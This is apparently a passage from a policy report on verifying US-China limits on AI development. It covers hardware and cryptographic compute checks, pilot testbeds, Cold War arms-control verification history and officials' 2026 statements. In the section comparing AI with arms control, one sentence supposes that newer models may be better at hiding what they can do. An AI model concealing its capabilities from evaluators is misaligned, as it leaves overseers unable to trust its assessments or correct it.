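A verifier could also ask a host to wipe its machines so that no hidden model or half-finished training run survives. The host fills the memory with random data, and the verifier requests random pieces of it to confirm that no space is left for anything else. In *Memory Wipes*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo used experiments on Nvidia H200 chips to estimate how long this would take on the newer GB200. A complete wipe would take about 24 hours because writing to the disks is slow. Leaving out the disks would cut this to about 43 minutes for one tray of chips, but data could then survive on them.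 An inspector could wipe a sample of machines, but wiping an entire data centre every week would use up a good part of its working time.

Location checks are meant to detect chips that leave a declared site. A trusted server could time a chip's signed reply. Light covers about 200 kilometres of fibre in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives over fibre within 5 milliseconds of the server's request puts the chip no more than 500 kilometres away. This could help show that a chip has not left a region, but it would not show what the chip is computing. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing a more direct approach, in which a separate controller gives each server an identity that auditors can compare with the server's physical location.

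### Pilots in 2026

Two projects have moved from individual tools to combinations of them. In one, Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of H200 chips that combines network taps with the method from *DiFR*, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot is close to the scheme Cankaya describes, but at a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial data centre.

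Lucid Computing is running racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month programme in which one group builds the safeguards and another tries to break them. In the first configuration, the chips attest which software and model they have loaded, while other equipment signs power readings and restricts network traffic. The attacking group is government-funded, controls the test plan, and publishes failures as well as successes. This independence is valuable because the designers have an interest in good results. Lucid says Amodo's review of the field ranks testing against attackers among its least developed parts.

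The pilots had not yet produced detection rates or running costs. Even good results from a few racks would not show that the tools work with the thousands of chips, running for months, that Baker and colleagues have in mind.

### Trust in the chipmaker

Unlike the other tools, confidential computing is already in commercial use. When a job starts, the chip calculates a hash of the code and signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. A customer can check the signature to learn which code is running, a process called attestation. The chip also keeps data encrypted outside a protected area, so the owner of the machine cannot read them. Baker and colleagues say that some versions of these features are already commonplace because they protect against hackers. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes linking attestations with cameras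 that reveal tampering and with records of who entered the building, so outsiders could check the state of a whole data centre.

A bank that rents computers can rely on the chipmaker and its contract, but under a treaty, China might have to trust a signature from Nvidia, an American company bound by American law. The United States would have to trust that a chip in a Chinese building still worked as Nvidia designed it. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach. They want open designs for the security features and a way to compare a finished chip with its published design. Manufacturers would then have to put the features into their leading products, and data centres might have to replace older chips.

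Cankaya doubts that two rival states can ever trust the same advanced chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip in a way that is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear scientists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Cankaya proposes putting at least three sets of computers in the sealed room, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them would receive the same data, and no verdict would leave until they agreed. The only parts everyone would have to trust are simple ones, such as fibre splitters, which both sides can examine under a microscope. Ordinary AI chips could do the heavy calculation even if nobody trusted them. They would not receive the host's declared answer, so a rigged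 chip could not simply copy it.

This design requires heavy guarding instead of trust in a manufacturer. Inspectors would have to watch who enters, how the cables run and whether any equipment emits suspicious signals. The verifier's computers in the sealed room would process model weights and customer data, so even a few leaked bits could matter. A deliberate disagreement between the computers could leak a little information, and the two states would have to agree in advance how many failed checks to tolerate.

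### Money, time and what money cannot buy

The field is small, and Cankaya thinks a shortage of people and of shared goals is holding it back. *DiFR* and the network-device paper both include authors from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and *DiFR* also has an author at Anthropic. In the United States, the Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends a consortium of industry and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium would run shared testbeds, offer prizes with philanthropic money and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. The think tank also recommends research programmes at two federal agencies that fund science and defence technology.

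The timelines depend on which part people are estimating. Lucid's tests alone will last a year and a half, while Harack and colleagues allow a few years for a whole data-centre system. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months once the equipment exists, but this is a design requirement, not a forecast.

The last column of this table is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Tool | Furthest stage reached | Main remaining gap |
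|---|---|---|
| Repeating a model's answers | Laboratory tests; pilot on one rack under way | Money and testing against attackers |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Proposals | Engineering, with error rates unknown |
| Network devices that commit to traffic | Design and small simulation; ordinary taps in commercial use | Money, then testing against attackers |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Laboratory tests on a 13-billion-parameter model | Technical: cost and exact rounding |
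| Confidential computing | Commercial use | Trust in the chipmaker and in the host |
| Sealed computers that rivals share | Design | Guarding, and consent to it |
| Judging what a calculation was for | Early demonstrations | Technical |

Tools for checking work that a host declares seem to need mostly more money and time. The basic components exist, the estimated costs are small next to the price of a data centre, and the first measurements of recomputation are good. The need to trust chipmakers is an obstacle to confidential computing, but Cankaya's design would avoid it if it survives testing. More money alone would not show what a calculation was for, and these tools would not find a data centre that a state had hidden from the start.

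The design would also require a government to let foreign guards or sensors stay permanently around its most valuable computers. A government might refuse this however well the equipment worked, even if it accepted every other part of the scheme.

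## What past arms negotiations show about technical and political objections

Putting foreign sensors next to a state's most secret work is an old idea. In the winter of 1962–63, American and Soviet negotiators discussed placing sealed earthquake recorders, nicknamed black boxes, on each other's territory to help enforce a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans suggested that each station keep an identical recording outside the sealed equipment, so the host would have the same data as its rival. Cankaya's fibre splitter would serve much the same purpose in a data centre. The two governments never agreed on how many stations to build or inspectors to admit.

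### The test ban of 1963: three inspections or seven

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, but it pushes outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards. An earthquake should first move the ground downwards at some stations. Background noise could hide the first movement of a weak event, so seismologists could detect many events that they could not identify. To determine whether one was an explosion, inspectors would have to visit the site and look for radioactive debris, drilling if necessary.

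When experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 to design a monitoring network, they had data from only one contained underground test, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). A few months later, the Americans announced that new tests had made the task look much harder. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, it was clear that the true number was about zero.

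American scientists found part of the mistake in 1962, when better data cut their yearly estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 to about 40. The earlier estimate had relied on records from 1932 and 1936. With the new figure, only 10 to 15 events of that size would remain unidentified. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains that the Soviets had disputed the American numbers from the start, but the Air Force's work was so secret that the error took years to discover.

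Some of the difficulties in detecting underground nuclear tests were real. In 1961 the Americans exploded a three-kiloton device 350 metres down in a New Mexico salt bed, and seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, at which it would have been classed as an earthquake. A country could also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Estimates of how much this would weaken the signal ranged from 10-fold to 300-fold. Romney testified in March 1963 that even without a cavity, a test of up to 20 kilotons in loose soil might escape detection.

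The United States reduced its demand for inspections on Soviet territory from about 20 a year in 1960 to between eight and ten in late 1962, and then to seven. The Soviet Union offered two or three. In an Eisenhower-era paper published by ICAAD, an advocacy organisation, American officials had insisted that any quota rest on "scientific facts and detection capabilities". But in January 1963, the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko asked the chief American negotiator, William Foster, for the figures connecting the number of seismic stations to the number of inspections. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, Foster doubted that an exact relationship existed and added that "political judgments of course came into play".

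In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963), the Romanian delegate, George Macovescu, accused the West of using science to hide political aims. The United States had about three times as many seismic events as the Soviet Union, he said, yet Washington proposed seven inspections for each. He argued that, on scientific grounds, seven inspections in the Soviet Union would require 21 in the United States, while seven in the United States would require only two or three in the Soviet Union. He expected the West to reply that the two countries should be treated equally, which he considered a political principle.

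Suppose 15 unidentified events occur in a year, inspectors choose at random which to visit, and a visit to the site of a test always reveals it. If one of the events was a test, seven visits would find it 47 percent of the time and three visits 20 percent. If three were tests, seven visits would find at least one 88 percent of the time and three visits 52 percent. Real inspectors would do better because they would pick the most suspicious events, though they would do worse if the cheating country had muffled its tests.

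Seismologists could supply the figure of 15, but which chance was good enough depended on what the treaty was meant to prevent. In August 1962 the American delegation argued that a single secret test could be valuable. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he would insist on a treaty that assured detection of a series of tests. Neither quota in the example is reassuring if the treaty must catch a single test. If it only needs to catch a series, seven looks fairly safe, and three might still deter a government that feared exposure.

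The Soviet position was no more scientific. Khrushchev maintained that inspections were unnecessary and that he was allowing two or three only to reach agreement, according to a note to Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. In his memoirs he gave a different reason, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into Soviet society.

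The Americans tried to make the visits less intrusive. In March 1963 they proposed limiting each one to an area of 500 square kilometres and letting the host exclude a sensitive defence installation. The inspectors could then continue without seeing it, or cancel without using up one of their seven visits. Moscow did not respond to these terms and wanted to settle the number of visits first, while Washington wanted to settle the terms first. In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called this an impasse in a letter to Khrushchev and suggested a quota spread over several years (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State*, 1963).

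Kennedy would have considered six inspections, or even five, if the two sides had agreed on how to carry them out. In July, however, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations without inspectors, and left underground testing legal.

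The Soviet Union had repeatedly proposed a complete test ban, so it seems to have objected more to inspections than to the ban itself. Objections in Washington were mixed. Kennedy wanted a ban but needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that the country needed tests in every environment to stay ahead, an objection that even perfect inspections would not have resolved.

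Later events support this reading. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor at the level the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the proposed network. Testing continued for decades. States signed a complete ban in 1996, but Senate Republicans blocked it, and George W. Bush attacked it as impossible to verify. By then, according to Burr and Montford, monitors could detect tests above one kiloton with high probability.

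### Intermediate-range missiles, 1987

In the 1980s the Soviet leadership came to think it needed less secrecy. Earlier leaders had feared American attack, but they also worried that openness to the West would make their own citizens doubt the system, according to *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021). The first big concession came in a separate negotiation in Stockholm in September 1986, when Moscow agreed that foreign inspectors could check military exercises on its territory and that it could not refuse them.

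The American demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere" became awkward when the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection and claimed the same access to American bases and factories. In the summer of 1987, the United States dropped its request to inspect undeclared sites.

Officials had a good technical reason to favour the narrower scheme. Until July, the plan was for each side to keep 100 warheads on these missiles. Once the two governments agreed to scrap all of them, inspectors no longer had to count, because any missile seen after the deadline would be a violation. Stopping production also made a hidden stock harder to keep in working order, since crews could not openly test or train with it. But Coe and Vaynman found that American officials also did not want Soviet inspectors visiting American plants. It is hard to say which reason mattered more.

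The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty gave each side short-notice visits to sites on an agreed list. It also let the United States station inspectors outside the gates of a factory at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union, and let the Soviet Union do the same at Magna, Utah. Neither side could search a suspicious building that was not on the list. To find hidden missiles, the two governments relied on their satellites and spies, and they accepted the remaining doubt. They agreed to this while the United States was accusing Moscow of breaking earlier treaties, including one on missile defence.

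The change in 1987 shows why demands for unlimited access should be treated with caution. A government risks little by making such a demand while the other side is certain to refuse, and the refusal then looks like the only obstacle. The government's real position becomes clear only when it has to open its own buildings on the same terms.

### Chemical weapons, 1993

The talks on chemical weapons followed a similar course. In April 1984, Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have let inspectors visit government sites at short notice, and governments could not have refused. In August 1987, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted the principle. By 1991, the United States, Britain and other allies were proposing a softer version that gave the host more time and more freedom to protect its secrets.

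Companies also had secrets to protect. The ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas also go into pesticides, dyes and ink, so inspectors would have to enter ordinary chemical plants. There they could learn a company's temperatures, catalysts, output or customers, which have nothing to do with weapons. Negotiators therefore wrote managed access into the convention, a method that grew partly out of practice inspections British officials had held at their own military sites.

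The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host limit what inspectors see when another member demands an inspection of a suspicious site. The host may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of entering all of them. It may also restrict the analysis of samples to whether particular banned chemicals are present. But a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in some other way.

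If inspectors ask to see a reactor that a company has covered with a sheet to hide its design, the manager can offer them a sample from the outlet pipe instead. The inspectors' instrument then reports only whether the sample contains a listed chemical. If she refuses the sample too, her refusal becomes evidence. The American offer of 1963 let a host keep inspectors out of a defence installation, but did not require the host to resolve their doubts.

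Managed access reassured chemical companies enough that their main American trade association supported ratifying the convention. Routine inspections of declared plants have gone on for decades. But no member requested an inspection of a suspicious site in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how managed access would work against a host with something to hide. The US government was less reassured than the companies. In 1998 Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention gives members no right to refuse.

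### The biological weapons protocol, 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol for checking compliance. The chairman's 2001 draft would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and vaccine plants, accept occasional visits, and allow investigations if another member suspected a violation.

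On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that further changes could not save it. His main reasons were that it would not improve anyone's ability to tell whether states were complying, and that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

The first reason, which is technical, is strong. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley points out in *War on the Rocks*. A state can grow an agent shortly before using it, so it needs no large stockpile, and it can clean the equipment afterwards. Visits to declared sites would also miss an undeclared one. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ plant from commercially available equipment to see how easily an enemy could do the same. The experiment supports Mahley's doubts about detection.

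Supporters of the protocol argued that declarations and visits would make cheating harder and give governments a way to investigate suspicions, which the convention lacked, though they never promised certainty. Some of them also complained that the draft was weak partly because the United States and its drug companies had resisted stronger visits. If they were right, the United States could not fairly blame the draft's weakness only on the difficulty of monitoring biology.

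The second reason is that giving inspectors access can expose secrets. Biotechnology companies can lose a valuable strain or production method in a single visit, and Vaynman and Volpe's point about widely used technologies applies fully to an industry that makes food and medicine. The government also had secrets to protect. The same newspaper report revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials considered the work defensive, but other countries might have seen it as a breach of the convention.

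Washington's two objections, that visitors would learn too little to catch a cheat but enough to do harm, are compatible, because a visitor can easily notice a trade secret and still be unable to recognise a weapons programme. More intrusive visits might have eased the first objection slightly while making the second much stronger. No level of access in or near the draft would have satisfied Washington on both counts.

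The second reason, the expected damage to companies and defence laboratories, probably decided the matter for the United States. The convention already had no verification, so an ineffective protocol would have done little harm beyond the expense, the paperwork and perhaps some false confidence. Daley also lists export controls among the causes of failure, alongside commercial confidentiality and biodefence.

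### Scoring 31 agreements

Four negotiations are a small sample, and all are well known because something dramatic happened. Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements on how intensive their verification is, to find out whether states check more dangerous weapons more closely. Their study from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, *Trust but Quantify*, came out of a two-day research event in April 2026.

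They gave each agreement a score from 0 to 100 based on six features:

- how many verification mechanisms it has
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or reject them
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether the parties or an independent body do the inspecting
- whether it provides for monitoring by satellites and other national means

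The first two features have the highest weights, at 2.0 each, and the next two have weights of 1.5. An interactive tool lets readers adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes.

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored on average about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (US–Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
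| New START (its successor with Russia) | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that the politics of a negotiation explain the exceptions better than the weapon's danger does. The two superpowers could demand strict checks of each other, while treaties with many members had weaker ones. For AI, they expect reporting duties and automatically triggered checks to be feasible, but think deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to obtain and justify.

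The general finding fits the four cases, but the scores are weak evidence for it. None of the six features measures politics, so the political explanation is the researchers' interpretation of what the scores don't account for. The Iran deal fits that explanation poorly, because it had several parties and only Iran had to accept limits and inspections on its nuclear programme. The Antarctic Treaty's low score is also odd, since the treaty lets members' observers go anywhere on the continent at any time. Above all, a database of agreements leaves out the talks that failed, so it can show which checks states accepted, but not whether the complete test ban of 1963 or the protocol of 2001 failed because of verification.

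### When the objection changes and the answer does not

In these negotiations, governments often described political choices in technical terms. The Americans presented a judgement about acceptable risk as a finding of seismology, and Khrushchev presented his fear of exposure as confidence in distant instruments. Both arguments had some merit, even though they suited the governments making them. The Americans had evidence of a monitoring problem, though they had exaggerated it, and Khrushchev's claim that distant monitoring was enough came close to being true within a decade.

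A technical problem could also look like a political one. By 1963 the public argument over a nuclear test ban had narrowed to whether there should be three or seven inspections a year. Compromising on five would still have done little about small tests in loose soil or in a cavity, which might never have registered as events to inspect. Negotiators could close this technical gap only by tolerating some cheating or by permitting small tests, as the Americans had proposed in 1960.

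Answering an objection did not always end the opposition. The chemical companies said they feared for their secrets, and most dropped their opposition once the treaty protected them. The United States called for unlimited inspections, then retreated when it could have them. Opponents of a complete test ban kept saying that nobody could verify it, even after the instruments had improved enormously. Only the chemical companies' stated objection was clearly their real one. This evidence is imperfect, because years passed between the objections and the answers, and governments and their rivals changed in the meantime.

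### Where the comparison with AI fails

Inspectors could confirm a suspected nuclear test or nerve agent from a small physical trace, by drilling for radioactive debris or taking a sample. Among limits on AI, a cap on training runs comes closest to this, because inspectors can count chips and repeat calculations. A model's dangerous abilities and the purpose of a request leave no such trace.

Managed access depends on showing inspectors what they need to see without revealing what the host wants to hide. A chemical company can cover its reactor and still hand over a sample. In an AI laboratory, the weights, code and training methods are often both the evidence inspectors need and the secrets the host wants to protect, so covering them may leave inspectors with nothing useful to examine.

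Seismologists also had time to improve detection. States set off more than 1,500 underground nuclear explosions in the three decades after 1963, and each one gave seismologists more data on the same physical process. Continued AI development gives evaluators more models to study, but newer models may behave differently and be better at hiding what they can do.

Past nuclear agreements were different bargains from a ban on dangerous AI. In 1987 the superpowers gave up one class of missile but kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a hidden missile would not have decided a war. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, which is harder to imagine if the winner of an AI race might keep its lead.

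AI is the easier case in one respect, because two governments that accepted the monitoring equipment would have little reason to argue over the number of checks. In 1963, each additional visit meant another team of foreigners with a helicopter and perhaps a drilling rig, so the difference between three and seven visits a year could matter a great deal. Sealed computers inside a data centre could repeat thousands of calculations without anyone else entering the building.

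## What the United States and China said about verifying AI limits

American and Chinese officials discussed AI several times in 2026, but in public they never discussed who would inspect what. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, had bargained over the number of inspections under a nuclear test ban. Most of what people in the two countries said about verifying AI limits came in television interviews, press briefings and commentaries, and the bluntest statement came from one of President Trump's advisers.

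### "We can't verify"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until May 2026 and still co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers. In mid-September, days after Amodei called for slower AI development, Sacks told Fox News that China had "already rejected" a slowdown. He said that, unlike in the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union, nobody could verify whether China was honouring a commitment on AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He argued that slowing down would therefore "hand the whole ball game to China".

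Taken literally, Sacks's claim is that verifying any commitment on AI is technically infeasible. The evidence does not support a claim that broad. If China admitted inspectors, they could largely verify compliance with a cap on training runs at declared data centres, but they could not establish that a Chinese model had no dangerous abilities. Sacks is right about some limits and wrong about others, and in the reported remarks he did not say which he had in mind.

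Sacks may have meant that the United States had no system ready to use. That was true in September 2026, when the most advanced pilots covered only a few racks of chips, but it is as much a reason to fund the missing tools as to give up on an agreement. He may also have meant that Beijing would never let American inspectors in. This is plausible given how Chinese officials treat state secrets, but he cited no inspection that China had refused.

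His comparison with the Cold War is weak on trust. The superpowers did not trust each other either, which is why they wanted inspections. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted an agreement for MIRI, also start from distrust but reach the opposite conclusion from his. Because the parties would not trust each other, their draft relies heavily on verification, including tracking AI chips. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while people kept access to today's safe AI applications.

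Sacks had also sounded more open in May, shortly before Trump flew to Beijing. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, he called talks with China worthwhile, though "a little bit limited" in what they could achieve. He thought the two governments might agree on cybersecurity standards, since neither wanted rogue actors to misuse AI models. He cited the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on AI and nuclear weapons as an earlier success. That understanding included no inspections.

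So in May he did not treat verification as a condition for every AI commitment. He could consistently accept unverified promises that required the United States to give up little and still demand proof before American companies slowed down, because secret cheating on a slowdown would do far more harm. That position is sensible but much narrower than "we can't verify".

### The race as a reason to refuse

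Sacks made a different argument in September, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He said that if "we just pause all development, they will race ahead", and that China was clearly not going to stop. This is a claim about what Beijing wants, which no inspection technology can change. It is also an argument against the United States pausing alone. Sacks did not say why China would reject a verified agreement, under which both countries would slow down together and each could see whether the other had done so.

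He probably would not have wanted such an agreement himself. In the same interview, he said that the fear of AI was turning into a panic, that companies could manage the risks and that he did not want to stop. A working inspection scheme would have removed only one of his objections.

Trump's position raises a similar doubt. He has often said that the country that leads in AI "wins", and that regulation would help China overtake the United States. A leader who believes this would see a cap as giving up a victory, even if he knew exactly what China was doing, and so would see no surplus to share, in Coe and Vaynman's terms.

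In November, Trump became more open to rules. *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026), quotes him after he met Xi in Shenzhen. Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, "super intelligence".

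Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles the AI talks with China, explained how these remarks fit together. He told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" in the race, and that keeping humans in charge of military operations was a separate matter. On that view, Washington could accept limits that don't slow the race. A cap on training runs would slow it directly, so the administration would probably reject one even with reliable inspectors.

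### Beijing's replies

Chinese officials and newspapers replied to Amodei more than to Sacks. In one essay, Amodei had asked for both cooperation with China and continued restrictions on its chip purchases. On 14 September, China's foreign ministry objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called his proposals a Cold War playbook. Neither reply, as quoted by the Associated Press, addressed how anyone would verify a slowdown.

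The closest thing to a Chinese position on that subject came from Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to state media. It said substantive talks could start only after the United States had shown that its safety rules were "equally effective for its own model companies". Americans may see this as a stalling tactic. Trump had just dismissed calls for stronger guardrails, so the United States was unlikely to meet the condition soon.

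The demand also makes some sense for verification, because a government that signs a limit on AI has to make its companies obey it. China's regulators already have the power to inspect AI companies, whereas American companies in September were mostly making voluntary promises, which they could withdraw. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what Washington would be able to guarantee. Evaluators inside American laboratories would partly address this, but Beijing would have to trust reports from people the companies had chosen.

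Other Chinese figures were warmer but no more specific. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. On 28 September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new dialogue an "important pathway" and said it rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. If Beijing applied reciprocity to inspections, Chinese inspectors would need the same access to American laboratories as American inspectors got in China.

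China's security services might be harder to persuade. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, warned in September that people could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to attack China's critical infrastructure. His ministry would presumably have a say in whether American inspectors, perhaps including some from those companies, could enter a Chinese data centre.

The dispute over chip export controls also makes verification harder. Counting chips is the most practical check on a cap, but a full list of China's AI chips would also let Washington see how well its controls were working and which smuggled chips it had missed. Chinese officials could easily see the inspectors as enforcing those controls. This is a guess, since they have not made the objection in public. They do want to renegotiate the controls, and Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system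 to China*, reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept the subject out of the September talks.

The controls may also make the chips harder to count. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best Washington lets them buy, while China tried to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Nvidia's sales records don't cover chips made in Chinese factories. Bessent thinks those chips are many years behind, which limits the problem for now.

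In none of these remarks did a Chinese official call limits on AI unverifiable, and none of them offered to admit inspectors either.

### People who think that checks are possible

In July 2026, AI company employees called for new pacing tools in a letter known as "Pacing the Frontier", taking a position between Sacks's and that of the most confident researchers. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* assesses the letter more sceptically. The writers found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but were less sure how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They still favoured some preparation, partly because they feared that a political backlash would produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban would be among the easiest limits on AI to verify, since construction sites are visible in satellite images.

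Amodei made verification part of his plan for slowing AI progress. The first step is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The second is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace of progress. The third is for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. He thus shares Sacks's worry but still supports slowing down. The steps need not happen strictly in order, and the first two can go ahead without China. In a television interview, he described the long-term aim as a speed limit on AI progress and said that agreeing on one with China would probably be very difficult.

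Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to make their models safe, and he says it does not mean halting training. Such a limit may be more acceptable than a halt, though it is harder to check. Inspectors would verify a halt by looking for training runs, but to verify pacing they would have to judge how well a company had used its time, and two governments could easily disagree about that.

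Amodo, the engineering firm building a verification pilot, suggests narrower promises, such as that certain chips are being used to answer users and not to train a model. The best checks depend on the promise, so a negotiator who starts with a precise one is much more likely to find a way to verify it.

A paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers takes a similar approach. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. They then discuss three approaches, which they consider complementary:

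- oversight-based verification
- proof-based verification
- infrastructure-based verification

Amodo's claim about chips that only answer users illustrates what these labels plausibly cover. Under oversight, evaluators would read the job logs and question staff. Under a proof-based check, the host would prove cryptographically that the declared model produced the recorded answers. Under infrastructure, devices on the cables or in the chips would reveal or prevent the heavy traffic that training needs. Someone who could forge the logs might still be unable to hide the traffic, which is a reason to combine the approaches.

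Shih and colleagues describe the mechanisms as varying in maturity, and say that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research, testing and discussions with governments and industry. They also want research that both countries can trust. That would help with a problem engineers cannot solve alone, since officials in Beijing might suspect that a device tested only by American laboratories was a spying tool. The paper shows that scholars from China and the West can agree on how to frame the problem, but it does not show that either government would accept the checks.

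Other experts would put off the hardest checks. In July, Mark MacCarthy (2026) proposed in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that the two countries begin by exchanging information about risks, without expecting an agreement. Later, a neutral body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would test models from both countries against them before release. MacCarthy suggests that Washington require platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face to host foreign open models only if they had passed. American inspectors would then not need to enter Chinese laboratories, because Chinese companies would have to pass the tests to reach American customers. The scheme would miss models that a government kept for itself, and tests can fail to reveal a model's abilities.

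In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes his preferred approach, "AI safety in parallel", as modest and pragmatic. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, asked for even less. She thought a formal agreement might be "near impossible", but that Trump and Xi could create political room by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, also included a joint statement by the two presidents among its requests for the September talks. Such a statement needs no verification because it does not limit what either country can do.

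### How to read these statements

Public statements are poor evidence of the speaker's motives. Sacks told CBS that politicians had an incentive to amplify fear of AI in an election season. By the same logic, an administration that opposed new rules had an incentive to play down that fear.

Who is speaking also matters. Bessent negotiates with Chinese officials, so his words commit the administration more than those of an adviser on television. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman states official policy, but the government can easily disown a post by Yuyuantantian. American accounts of Xi's commitments need checking against Chinese ones.

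A government risks nothing by saying that a rival would cheat, or would have to move first, while nobody is making an offer. The United States, for example, dropped its demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections once Moscow accepted the idea. The last two columns of this table are an interpretation of the statements.

| Statement | Obstacle it would describe, if true | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
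| "We can't verify" (David Sacks) | Technical infeasibility or a method not yet built; political infeasibility if he meant access | A joint trial at a real data centre |
| China has "already rejected" slowing down (David Sacks) | A limit that Beijing does not want | Beijing's answer to an offer of a mutual, verified limit |
| The leader in AI "wins" (Trump) | A limit that Washington does not want | Washington's answer to the same offer |
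| American rules must come first (Yuyuantantian) | Doubt that Washington can bind its companies, or an excuse | Beijing's response if Congress passed binding rules |
| Mechanisms vary in maturity (Shih and colleagues) | Methods not yet built | Published results from pilots and attacks on them |

By the end of November 2026, none of these tests had taken place in public. The two governments' actions in the meantime are therefore better evidence than the remarks, though those actions leave much uncertain.

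### The dialogue and the incident channel

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Chinese officials presented a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The roadmap lists verification and access among the concerns that could complicate the talks. Four months after the summit, the dialogue had made little progress.

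On 20 September, Bessent and Greer met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He called this a communication channel, not a treaty, and said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. According to Stanciuc, the first Chinese account of the meeting mentioned that the two sides had discussed AI but not the proposal.

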